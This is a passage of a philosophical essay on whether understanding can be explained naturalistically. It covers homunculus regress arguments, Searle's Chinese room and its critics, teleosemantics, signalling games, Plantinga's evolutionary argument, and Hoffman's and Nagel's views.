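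Dennett calls this Hume's Problem. Hume refused to put a self inside the mind to read its ideas, and supposed that each idea leads to the next by association. Dennett thinks this account was bound to fail, because the ideas would have had to understand themselves.

In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), Jerry Fodor told a deliberately silly story about how we tie our shoes. A little man in the head keeps a library. When we want to tie our shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button marked with that instruction, and wheels and levers move the hand.

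Fodor thought the story was better than it sounds, because the explanation lies in the instructions and the little man only stands in for mechanisms that nobody can yet describe. Fodor also suggested giving the little man subordinates. The little man could call a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who has his own workers, one to look for signs of a shoelace and another to bend the fingers of the left hand.

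The worker who bends fingers need not know what a shoe is, and this offers a way out of the regress. The regress is endless if each new agent needs the whole ability that we set out to explain. To end it, the analysis must reach jobs that need no understanding after a finite number of steps. It isn't enough for each agent to need a little less understanding than the last, since the amounts could keep shrinking forever without reaching zero.

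### Armies of idiots

Stich and Nichols trace this strategy from Fodor's article to Dennett and the philosopher William Lycan. Dennett took his model from computer programmers. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the task into smaller ones, such as recognising questions and telling subjects from predicates. The programmer thinks of each task as a clerk's job, then divides it among less clever clerks. At the bottom, the clerks only have to pick the larger of two numbers, or remember whether to answer yes or no when asked, which a machine can do. Dennett calls the clerks homunculi, and writes that one gets rid of the clever ones by "organizing armies of such idiots to do the work".

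Philosophers call this method functional analysis. It explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities and showing how they are organised, as the wiring diagram of the half-adder explains how the circuit adds.

Dennett thinks that if a program runs, we can be certain the analysis has left no homunculus in place, because a computer will not fill a gap in its instructions as a human reader would. He is right about whatever task the program performs, but a program that prints the right answers shows only that somebody has analysed how to print right answers. One of Dennett's own examples is Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which moved imaginary blocks around a table and could give a reason for each move, ending with the fact that the user had asked it to. Winograd had stored that last sentence in the program for such occasions. Nothing SHRDLU did showed any grasp of the difference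 between a request and an order.

Dennett also argues that any explanation of intelligence must end with jobs for machines. He relies on Church's thesis, which implies that a simple kind of machine that Alan Turing described can carry out any procedure a person could follow by rote. The argument is roughly this:

1. A complete explanation of intelligence leaves no intelligence unexplained, so its most basic steps must require none.
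2. A step that requires no intelligence is one that any fool could do by rote.
3. A machine can do whatever people can do by rote.
4. So a complete explanation of intelligence describes something that a machine could do.

Dennett admits that he cannot prove Church's thesis or show that a complete psychology is possible. A critic of naturalism can therefore accept his argument but deny that understanding can be explained in simpler terms. Leibniz, for example, could say that perceiving is simply what monads do. The argument leaves two possibilities, that understanding is mechanical or that nobody can explain it in terms of anything simpler.

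### How to recognise a face

Lycan worked out an imaginary example in a 1987 book, which Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, describes in detail. The ability to recognise a face belongs to a team. A viewpoint locator determines whether the face is turned left, right or straight ahead, and an analyser turns its features into a code. A librarian looks for a matching code in memory and finds the name attached to it. A public relations officer then has the speech routine say the name. Each member of the team can have a team of its own:

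| Agent | Job | What does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | Naming the person in view | Viewpoint locator, analyser, librarian, public relations officer, speech routine |
| Analyser | Turning the view into a code | A projector that lays a grid over the face, and a scanner |
| Scanner | Reporting each square of the grid as 0 or 1 | A light meter, and a device that reports how dark the square is |
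| Light meter | Responding to light | Light-sensitive chemicals |

The librarian's work divides just as easily. A row of XOR gates like the one in the half-adder can compare two codes digit by digit. Adding circuits can count the differences, and another circuit can pick the stored face with the fewest, without any of these parts recognising anybody.

Johnson objects that Lycan treats abilities as things made of smaller things, as cells are made of molecules. A gene, by contrast, simply is a stretch of DNA, described by what it does. Similarly, once we have divided face recognition into jobs, we still have to find out which cells do them. Gesell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, argue that the levels we find by dividing up a person's abilities may not match those we find by starting from neurons. A coherent analysis may therefore be false of the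 brain. But a single possible arrangement of mindless parts that yielded understanding would refute step 2 of the general argument, whether or not human brains work that way.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to all talk of librarians and analysers. Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that they think psychological words make sense only when applied to a whole animal. This is a good reason not to take the librarian literally, but it doesn't undermine naturalism, because if only whole animals understand, then a whole has something that its parts lack. Dennett can also say that the vocabulary is temporary, since once the analysis is complete there is nothing left for such words to describe.

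A greater difficulty is that the face recogniser produces the right name without understanding who the person is, so the example doesn't show that anyone could divide up an insight in the same way.

### Dividing an insight

Dennett discusses insight, starting from the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose. Many programs work like this, with one part that generates possible solutions and another that tests them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described something similar in a 1908 lecture. He lay awake one night after drinking black coffee and felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. Dennett suspects that Poincaré partly reconstructed this afterwards, but accepts the division of labour between generating and choosing.

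A pupil who wonders why two odd numbers have an even sum might think of doubling one of them, or of dividing each into pairs. The second idea works, and the part of her that recognises this, the tester, seems to have the insight, so it needs an analysis too. Some of the tester's job is easy to divide into steps that need no understanding. If someone writes out the proof in a formal language, a computer can check each line by comparing the shapes of the symbols with a list of permitted steps.

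Yet a clerk could check every line in this way without understanding why the theorem is true. Dennett would have to add further jobs, such as explaining the proof, applying it and spotting a faulty version. An army of idiots could seemingly do each of these, but a critic will deny that doing them all amounts to insight.

Dennett warns against confusing explaining with explaining away. He says that analysing intelligence into parts that have none does not show that nobody is intelligent. His example is Poincaré, who was a genius although no part of him was. The warning is fair, but it does not help us decide whether the list of jobs is complete.

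### Minsky's society of agents

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave the proposal its fullest form in *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book of 270 short essays. He calls the parts of a mind agents and says that each does only "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all". He asks, among other things, how agents could want or understand anything and what happens when they disagree.

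Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder turns on another called Add, which turns on Find, Get and Put, and these turn on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Minsky says we must check at every step that no agent is itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory will be like a famous chess-playing machine that turned out to have a person inside.

No single agent knows how to build a tower. Minsky says that to explain the skill we must describe both the agents and how they are related. Builder seems from outside to know its job, but inside it is just a few switches that turn one another on and off, much like the parts that push one another in Leibniz's mill. Minsky says that whether Builder really knows its job "depends on how you look at it".

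This is reasonable for Builder, but less so for people. When a pupil sees why a theorem is true, she sees it from her own point of view, not just somebody else's. Minsky could reply that the relations among the switches exist whether or not anyone looks, and that only our choice of the word "know" depends on our purposes. He would then have to explain why the word fits the pupil in a way that it doesn't fit Builder.

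Minsky also notices that Find has a surprisingly hard job. It must not choose a block that is holding up the tower, so it would have to "understand" the scene (his quotation marks) in terms of what it is trying to do. By his own rule, Find needs a team of simpler agents. One of them could simply keep a list of the blocks already in the tower and reject those, but this replaces understanding the scene with checking a list. Understanding may always turn out to be something like this, or we may no longer be explaining understanding. A critic can raise that doubt at every level of the analysis.

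Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still accepted the general idea but regretted his talk of committees and machines. He now thought that neurons compete for energy and influence, whereas a computer supplies power to all its circuits and none risks going without. He concluded that he had stopped the regress of homunculi at least one step too early. He also suggested that people doubt a computer could care about anything because nothing inside it is at risk. Dennett still denied that single neurons are conscious, arguing that athlete's foot would then have to be conscious too. His revision may help explain caring, but it does not put any understanding into the parts.

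### The Chinese room

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a machine could pass such a test without understanding anything. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a person can infer that he did not. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

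Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which Chinese characters to hand out in response to others, and they identify the characters only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and his responses "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not know that the story is about a restaurant, or even that it is a story. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, and he still does not understand the Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

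Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, puts the argument more formally:

1. Programs are purely formal, since they deal with symbols without regard to meaning.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols without regard to meaning is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle does not oppose naturalism. He says that human beings are machines that think, and that specific processes in the brain cause their thoughts, much as the hormone angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus to cause some kinds of thirst. So he rejects step 2 of the general argument. He denies only that the organisation a program describes could be enough by itself for understanding. But he admits that science knows little about how brains produce mental states. A critic of naturalism can accept everything Searle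 says about programs and ask why chemical reactions should be able to produce understanding if programs cannot.

### Memorising the rules

An obvious reply, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that he is only one part of the system in the room, along with the rules, the paper and the stored characters. He may understand no more Chinese than a single neuron does, while the whole system understands it. Unless he can answer this reply, he commits the fallacy of composition.

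Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be part of him. He says that he still would not understand Chinese, and so neither would the system.

This last inference is unsafe, because something could be true of a system inside Searle without being true of Searle. A woman's heart can weigh three hundred grams, for example, while she weighs sixty kilograms. Searle's sincere statement in English that he understands no Chinese is weak evidence about that system, just as a split-brain patient can be wrong about what his own left hand has drawn. If somebody asked Searle in Chinese whether he understood the language, the rules would produce a fluent yes, but that is also weak evidence, because they would produce it whether or not anything understood.

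Searle's better point is that the part of him that understands English can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese only connects one squiggle with another. So anyone who thinks the second part understands Chinese needs a reason other than the quality of its answers.

One suggestion is to put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that the symbols have some connection with things like hamburgers. This agrees with Block's view that a brain's thoughts depend partly on its surroundings. Searle replies that he could sit inside the robot and follow his rules without knowing that some of the characters come from a camera and others move the legs. His defenders and critics can then repeat the argument about whether the whole system understands. But Searle is right that anyone who makes this suggestion concedes that understanding depends on more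 than a program. A naturalist can accept this, since the robot's body and the objects around it are also part of nature.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that readers agree with Searle only because they imagine far too simple a program. A program that could discuss any story sensibly would need enormous knowledge of the world and many layers of organisation. This gives us a reason to distrust our first reaction to the Chinese room, but complexity alone does not explain how symbols get their meaning.

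### The luminous room

Paul Churchland and Patricia Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, also doubted that such reactions are good evidence. They agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but said that he had no right to be sure of his third premise. To show why, they constructed a similar argument about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
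3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

They imagine someone offering this argument soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third premise, the objector describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory he is producing electromagnetic waves, yet the room is pitch-black. The objector is wrong because light does consist of such waves, but the man moves the magnet about a million billion times too slowly for human eyes to detect the waves he produces.

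The example shows that failing to notice or imagine a connection is poor evidence that there is none. The Churchlands add that in the eighteenth century, Bishop Berkeley could not see how compression waves in air could be sound. But Maxwell had evidence for his theory beyond the weakness of the objections to it. He calculated from electrical measurements how fast the waves should travel, and the answer was close to the known speed of light. His theory also explains why the room looks dark. Nobody had comparable evidence that handling symbols in the right way amounts to understanding them, and the Churchlands did not claim otherwise. They said that only further research could settle the question.

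Searle replied that research could not settle the question. Physicists could discover what electromagnetic waves do, he argued, but symbols as such do nothing except lead to the next step of the program. He also imagined getting bored in the Chinese room and treating the characters as moves in a game of chess, while somebody at the window took them for predictions about the stock market. Since these interpretations are all possible, he said, the symbols have no meaning of their own. It may be very hard to find rules that make sense both as a conversation and as a game of chess, but Searle could answer that this difficulty would not give the characters a meaning.

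The Churchlands expected more from networks modelled on the brain, in which many simple units work at once and learning changes the strength of the connections. Searle answered with a Chinese gym full of people who each do the work of one unit, though none of them knows Chinese. The Churchlands pointed out that no neuron understands English either. They also calculated that a brain-sized gym would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of ten thousand Earths, since a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each and the gym needs one person per connection. Nobody can picture such a gym, which again weakens the appeal to intuition. The programs that now converse in Chinese are trained networks, so they resemble the gym more than the room. But they also run on ordinary computers, and Searle held that one man with a rule book could compute whatever such a network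 computes.

### Who assigns the symbols

In the Chinese room, Searle took it for granted that a computer handles symbols. In his 1990 lecture on whether the brain is a digital computer, Searle withdrew even that. His argument there is roughly:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols such as 0 and 1.
2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Somebody has to treat it as one.
3. So nothing computes because of its physics alone.
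4. So computation cannot explain how there came to be minds that treat things as symbols.

He argues that computing, unlike a heart's pumping, depends on an observer, because a voltage is a 1 only if somebody counts it as a 1. With enough freedom to decide what counts as what, he says, we could describe the wall behind him as running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

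This is also an attack on Dennett's way of stopping the regress. Searle gives the example of a computer that multiplies six by eight. The homunculus at the top can multiply. The one below it can only add, and those further down can only convert numbers into binary or operate on binary digits. Those at the bottom can say only "zero" and "one". Dennett thinks that a machine can replace these last homunculi. Searle replies that the machine has only voltages, and that these count as zeros and ones only if someone interprets them that way. The user does this for a computer bought in a shop, and Searle asks who could be the user of a brain.

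The half-adder is a good test of this argument. It has two input wires and two output wires, and each can be at either of two voltages. We can choose which voltage counts as 1 on each wire, so there are sixteen ways to label the circuit. Each gives a different table of results, and the circuit adds in only one of them. Searle is therefore right that we cannot tell from the voltages alone that the circuit adds.

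But the circuit also limits what we can say it computes. None of the sixteen labellings makes it multiply. Multiplying two binary digits gives only two answers, 0 and 1, but the half-adder's output wires take three combinations of voltages, and relabelling cannot turn three into two. The circuit also determines how the outputs would have changed if we had changed the voltage on one input wire. Someone who says that a wall runs WordStar has only matched the molecules' actual movements to the program's steps, and has given no reason to think that the wall would have responded as WordStar does if a user had pressed a different key.

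Searle expected this reply. He grants that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks a state would still count as part of a computation only if someone gave it that role. Defenders of the computer model can give up these assigned roles and keep the causal structure, which does not depend on an observer, contrary to Mendelssohn's view of order. If understanding depends on such a structure in the brain, Searle's argument does not apply to it.

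A structure that fits sixteen tables does not settle what the circuit's states stand for, but the circuit's surroundings may help to. Suppose an engineer installs a half-adder in a two-seat car. A high voltage on an input wire means that someone is sitting in one of the seats, and the outputs control a display of the number of people in the car. Calling the high voltage 1 is then no longer arbitrary, because only that labelling matches the number of people. Searle could say that the engineer has taken the place of the interpreter. To answer him, a naturalist has to explain how brain states could come to stand for things in the world without an engineer to connect them. The naturalist also has to say what a brain does that the car does not, since nobody thinks the car understands that two people are sitting in it.

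## Natural selection as an explanation of understanding, 1984 to the present

No engineer connected the states of a brain to the world, as one might connect a half-adder's wires to the seats of a car. Naturalists usually say that natural selection made the connection by preserving brains whose states matched their surroundings. Selection might explain why brain states mean anything, why most of our beliefs are true, or why anyone grasps what a belief means and why it holds. An explanation of one of these need not explain the others. For example, a brain full of false beliefs still has meaningful states, and a reliable almanac contains thousands of true sentences without understanding any of them.

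### What a frog's signal means

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed that a signal's meaning depends on how it helped the ancestors of the creatures that use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that her theory always involves a producer, which makes the signal, and a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving often saved their ancestors when danger was near and otherwise wasted energy, so the slap means danger at that place and time.

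Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system sends a signal when something small and dark moves nearby, and another system shoots out the tongue in response. On Millikan's theory, the signal means "frog food" because the tongue system spread among frogs by catching food. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has therefore made a mistake, even though nobody designed it to catch food.

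This offers a standard by which a brain that answers 5 to 68 plus 57 has gone wrong. Millikan (1990) defended the idea in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* with the example of male hoverflies, which intercept passing females by turning through an angle that follows a simple rule. If a female's image is 20 degrees from the centre of a male's view and moving outwards at 300 degrees per second, the rule subtracts a tenth of the speed from the angle and adds 180, so he turns 170 degrees. No fly knows this rule, but the mechanism spread because flies that conformed to the rule met females. A damaged fly that turns 150 degrees has failed to follow the rule rather than followed a different one.

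A sceptic can invent a rule that agrees with this one except at some angle that no fly has ever encountered. Millikan answers that only the simpler rule explains why past flies succeeded, since an exception that never applied explains nothing. This is a fair answer to anyone who already prefers simple laws to laws with unused exceptions, as scientists do.

Our ancestors did not survive by adding 68 and 57, so Millikan needs to explain how people acquire new purposes. She points out that a newly hatched chick has to learn which hen is its mother, yet it follows her as evolution designed it to. She thinks learning can similarly give us the purpose of adding. What I mean by "plus" then depends partly on a history I may know nothing about, and Millikan accepts that meaning is "neither a state of awareness nor an epistemological given". Ross, who was certain that he added, would find this hard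 to accept. But people could recognise water for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was made of, and we may know our own meanings in the same way.

Philosophers who accept this approach disagree about what particular signals mean. Karen Neander held that the frog's signal means "something small, dark and moving", because its eyes cannot respond to nutritional value. Paul Pietroski described imaginary creatures called kimu, which climb a hill every morning because they enjoy seeing red things there. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley, and so the ability to detect red spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the state red things cause in a kimu means "fewer snorf this way", even if no living kimu could recognise a snorf. Millikan accepts this implication, but Pietroski thought it absurd, since a kimu would happily run into a crowd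 of snorf to reach a red flag.

In a harder case, which resembles Block's swamp brain, lightning in a swamp happens to assemble an exact duplicate of Donald Davidson. The duplicate has no history of selection or learning, so on Millikan's theory its thoughts are not about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, which defends this kind of theory, reports an informal survey of naturalist philosophers in which this consequence was the main reason for rejecting such theories. A defender can reply that our intuitions about the duplicate are poor evidence, since nobody has met one. But the case makes it doubtful that selection could explain insight, because the duplicate would follow a proof exactly as Davidson did.

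Millikan's theory was not meant to explain understanding. According to an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of this kind are meant to explain how there can be meanings to grasp, and not usually how we grasp or understand them.

### A code that nobody understands

The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later studied how simple creatures might learn to play them. In one such game, a scout sees whether food is at the river or in the wood, with both equally likely. The scout can chirp or growl. A partner hears the call and goes to one of the two places. If the partner finds the food, they both eat.

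To model learning, we give the scout one urn for the river and one for the wood, each containing a chirp ball and a growl ball. The partner has one urn for chirps and one for growls, each containing a river ball and a wood ball. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, does what the ball specifies and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn, and otherwise the urns stay the same.

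Here is one way the first four rounds could go, with the chance of each draw in brackets. The players start with a 50% chance of success.

| Round | Food | Scout | Partner goes to | Result | Chance of success next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | River | Chirps (1/2) | River (1/2) | Success | 51% |
| 2 | Wood | Chirps (1/2) | River (2/3) | Failure | 51% |
| 3 | Wood | Growls (1/2) | Wood (1/2) | Success | 56% |
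| 4 | River | Chirps (2/3) | River (2/3) | Success | 59% |

The river urn now contains three chirp balls and one growl ball, and the wood urn has one chirp ball and two growl balls. A chirp now has a 69% chance of coming from a scout who has seen food at the river, up from 50%. With different luck in the first round, a chirp might have come to mean the wood.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that the proportion of successes approaches 100% with probability 1. Play converges on one of the two perfect codes, and each is equally likely. One number helps explain why. It is the number of chirp balls in the river urn times the number of growl balls in the wood urn, minus the product of the other two counts. It is 0 at the start, when the calls carry no information, and 5 after the four rounds above. A positive number favours one code and a negative number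 the other. Random draws keep the number from staying at zero. When the counts are measured as shares of all the scout's balls, the number moves further from zero on average whenever it is not zero, until one code is perfect.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, showed that in larger games, with more states and signals, players can also settle on a flawed code. With three places and three calls, for example, they may use one call for both the river and the wood and the other two for a marsh, so that they succeed only two times in three. Hu and colleagues assume only that players remember their own past results and do more of what has succeeded, so the players need not know that they are communicating.

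So meaning can arise without anyone who understands it. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes such meaning as a property of the whole signalling system that does not require the players to bring any meaning of their own. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine goes further and holds that signals are meaningful exactly to the extent that they lead to successful coordination. This definition is clear, but two sets of urns satisfy it even though urns do not know where the food is.

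The model also assumes that the scout's inner states already match the world before the game begins, since the scout draws from the river urn whenever there is food at the river. The game explains how calls come to match the world too, but the first inner state to mean anything needs an explanation like Millikan's.

An ordinary urn player also does not build new meanings from old ones. If one part of a message gives the kind of food and another gives the place, the player treats "fish, river" and "fish, marsh" as unrelated messages, so learning the first does not help with the second. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) develops receivers that learn what the parts of a message mean. This is closer to what a person does with a sentence, though "understanding" here still means responding correctly.

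### Plantinga on beliefs that only have to work

A signal can have a meaning even if it is usually wrong. Male hoverflies chase pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges, and only occasionally a female, but a quick response succeeds often enough for the mechanism to survive. In 1993, Alvin Plantinga asked why human beliefs should be any more reliable.

Plantinga takes naturalism to be the view that there is no God or anything like God, and he assumes that naturalists are materialists about people. He calls our faculties reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. His argument, restated in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, is roughly this:

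1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is low, or we cannot tell what it is.
2. So anyone who accepts both has a reason to doubt that their own faculties are reliable.
3. That is also a reason to doubt everything those faculties lead them to believe, including naturalism.
4. So nobody who sees this can rationally accept both naturalism and evolution.

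Lewis had argued that naturalism leaves no room for reasoning, while Plantinga argues only that it gives us no right to trust our reasoning. He quotes Charles Darwin's "horrid doubt" about whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind. Darwin wrote this in 1881 about his conviction that the universe is not the result of chance, and did not extend the doubt to science.

To support the first premise, Plantinga lists four ways belief could relate to behaviour. Beliefs might have no effect on behaviour. They might affect it only through their physical properties, as with Dretske's soprano. Their content might affect behaviour but do harm. In these three cases, he says, selection would not favour true beliefs. The fourth possibility is that the content of beliefs affects behaviour and helps us survive. Even then, false beliefs might lead to behaviour that helps us survive. A prehistoric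 man called Paul might run from a tiger because he thinks it is a friendly pussycat and that the best way to pet it is to run away.

The overall probability is an average over these cases, weighted by how likely each is. If the chance of reliable faculties is 10% in each of the first three cases and 90% in the fourth, the overall probability is 30% when the fourth case has a 25% chance and 82% when it has a 90% chance. So a lot depends on whether a naturalist can expect the content of beliefs to make a difference.

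Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that selection works only on variants that actually occur. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them with machine guns because no zebra ever had a gun, not because running works better. Plantinga would therefore have to show that our ancestors included people with systematically false but equally useful beliefs. Plantinga suggests that a creature might take every tree for a witch-tree and behave just as we do, but that creature would still be right about where the trees are, even though it was wrong about witches.

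Fitelson and Sober also argue that beliefs could be related to behaviour without causing it. One gene can produce both resistance to malaria and anaemia, for example, although the resistance does not cause the anaemia. If a single brain process likewise produced a belief and an action, selection for the action could affect the belief. Nobody can tell without investigation whether that selection would make the belief more accurate.

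Their other main criticism concerns a separate argument, in which Plantinga tried to show that evolutionary naturalism is probably false, given that our faculties are reliable. They point out that drawing the seven of diamonds has a chance of only 1 in 52 but does not show that anything was wrong with the deck. They also found that his probabilities were inconsistent. If naturalism and theism are the only serious alternatives and start out about equally likely, and if reliable faculties have a 10% chance under naturalism, the overall chance of reliable faculties cannot exceed 55%, but Plantinga put it close to 100%. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga admitted an error in this argument but said that the main one was unaffected.

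That is right, because the main argument is about what a naturalist may trust. If I have reason to doubt my faculties, I can't remove the doubt by using them to collect evidence that they are reliable. But Fitelson and Sober point out that a theist is no better off, since anyone who trusts their mind because God made it relies on that mind to believe in God. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, questions the step from a low probability to a reason for doubt. A given lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning, but its owner need not doubt the announcement that it has won. More recently, Neels, in *Interpreting the probabilities in Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism*, argues that Plantinga's other views limit what he can mean by probability here, so the argument applies less widely than he claims.

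Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, attacks the first premise by linking what a belief is about to the behaviour it tends to produce. If a brain state combines with thirst to send people five miles south, it is probably the belief that there is water five miles south. Selection will favour people who are in that state when there is water there, and so will favour true beliefs even if content as such causes nothing. Plantinga could answer that the same state might send people south for other reasons, if their desires were as odd as Paul's. But thirst also has a function, and Law's link becomes stronger if desires as well as beliefs get their content from what they did for our ancestors.

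### Eyes tuned to survival

The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that selection does not favour accurate perception, whereas Fitelson and Sober thought simple perceptual beliefs might be very reliable. In simulations he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, artificial creatures competed for territories containing resources. Some saw how much of a resource there was, while others saw only a signal tuned to how useful it would be. The creatures tuned to usefulness often drove the accurate ones to extinction, particularly when seeing more detail took more time and energy.

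For example, suppose pools have salt levels from 1 to 6, and drinking from them is worth 0, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 0 points, since too much salt is as bad as too little. A creature can see only two colours. If it sees levels 1 to 3 as red and 4 to 6 as green, it can tell which of two differently coloured pools is saltier. But pools of each colour are worth 2 points on average, so the colours do not help it choose. If it instead sees levels 3 and 4 as green and all the others as red, green pools are worth 4 points and red ones average only 1. The creature can now score more by choosing green, although the colours no longer show it which pool is saltier.

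In 2021 Hoffman and his colleagues published a theorem supporting this. They showed that if we pick at random how the states of the world affect survival, an accurate perceiver will almost always lose to one tuned to usefulness, provided both can distinguish many states. Hoffman concludes that objects in space are like icons on a computer screen, which help us do things but look nothing like the electronics behind them.

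The theorem depends on treating all ways of assigning payoffs as equally likely. In nature, pools with similar salt levels usually have similar effects. Creatures also have more than one need. Suppose that after a hot day a pool is worth as many points as its salt level. The eyes tuned to the earlier need are then useless for choosing a pool, because red and green pools both average 3.5 points. The eyes that show which pool is saltier do well, because green pools average 5 points and red ones 2. Which eyes are better overall depends on how often each need arises.

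In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues reported simulations of this kind in which selection favoured accurate perception when creatures had to use the same perceptual system for many changing goals. Manolo Martínez had argued in 2019 that Hoffman's result holds only for creatures that respond to a single cue. He argued that a creature that combines several sources of information to judge what is useful does better if it first works out what is there.

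These results and Hoffman's simulations start from different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other. The assumptions of Berke and Martínez fit us better, since people use their eyes to find food, make tools and recognise friends. But selection can favour accuracy about the features that matter to many goals and still leave us wrong about the rest. None of the simulated creatures reasons about why anything is so.

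### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett built on his account of armies of idiots in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where he calls the abilities of simple organisms "competence without comprehension". A termite mound can look remarkably like Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings and reasons for his design, but no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett says there are good reasons for the mound's shape, though nobody had them in mind when the termites built it. He credits Darwin with discovering that a process without understanding can design such things, and Turing with discovering that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

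Dennett thinks that comprehension consists of competences and comes in degrees. He describes a series of creatures, each able to do more than the last. The simplest have fixed responses. The next learn from rewards, like the players with urns. Others can try out an action in an inner model of the world before they risk it. Human beings can also use thinking tools inherited from their culture, such as words, numerals and diagrams. A pupil who divides numbers into pairs is using tools that took many generations to develop.

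This is a plausible history of how thinkers arose, and it explains why nobody can identify the first one. It also shows why understanding is useful. The urn players need new trials whenever the food moves, but a pupil who follows the proof about odd numbers doesn't need to test any more.

But a gradual history does not settle what the later stages consist of. Someone who thinks insight is more than competence can accept the whole series and say that insight appeared somewhere along it. Dennett would reply that once a pupil has all the relevant competences, there is nothing left to add. This is the same disagreement as the one over the army of idiots. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the book in 2017, rejected the related claim that consciousness is an illusion like the one a computer's screen creates for its user. He thought nothing could be more certain to us than our own experience.

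### The reach of reason

Nagel argued in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that the standard materialist view of evolution is almost certainly false. As an essay in *Commonweal* explains, he accepts that living and thinking beings emerged gradually over about four billion years, but he doubts that materialism makes this intelligible.

His argument about reason starts from the difference between reasoning and perception. I can trust my eyes partly because I understand how accurate eyes would have helped my ancestors. But suppose I am driving south late in the afternoon, and I notice that the sun is shining in my eyes. I see that my beliefs about the time, my direction and the position of the sun cannot all be true. I do not conclude this from the fact that my ancestors benefited from avoiding contradictions. I see it directly, and I would have to rely on the same ability to follow any theory about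 my ancestors. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reason lets us grasp truths that hold however things appear to us, including many that never affected anyone's survival.
2. An adequate account of nature must make it intelligible, and not a mere accident, that there are beings who can do this.
3. Natural selection explains only why abilities that helped our ancestors survive became common.
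4. So natural selection does not adequately explain reason.

Even Plantinga's critics can accept part of his argument. He had joked that only the occasional assistant professor of logic needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. Fitelson and Sober replied that we should expect evolution to make people better at practical matters than at philosophy, theology and theoretical science, as they seem to be. But practical needs do not obviously explain how well people have done in mathematics.

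A naturalist can say that abilities often reach further than the needs that produced them, as in the reply to Wallace about algebra. The proof about odd numbers is an example, since someone who can divide a handful of nuts into pairs and notice one left over has a method that works for any number of nuts. A method that stopped at 57 would be more complicated. Dennett adds that culture extends these abilities, since people inherit methods of calculation and correct one another's mistakes. This explains how creatures shaped by practical needs could get right answers about numbers that no ancestor ever counted, but not what it is to see why an answer must be right, which Nagel thinks also needs explaining.

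Elliott Sober, reviewing *Mind and Cosmos* in 2012, rejected Nagel's demand that remarkable facts not be accidents. Evolution often produces improbable results, and we can explain how each came about without showing that it was likely. Every person's exact combination of genes was extremely improbable, but nobody looks for a law of nature that favoured it. This is a good objection if Nagel's complaint is only that thinkers were unlikely. He could still ask how the physical facts about a brain amount to seeing a contradiction, however likely that brain was.

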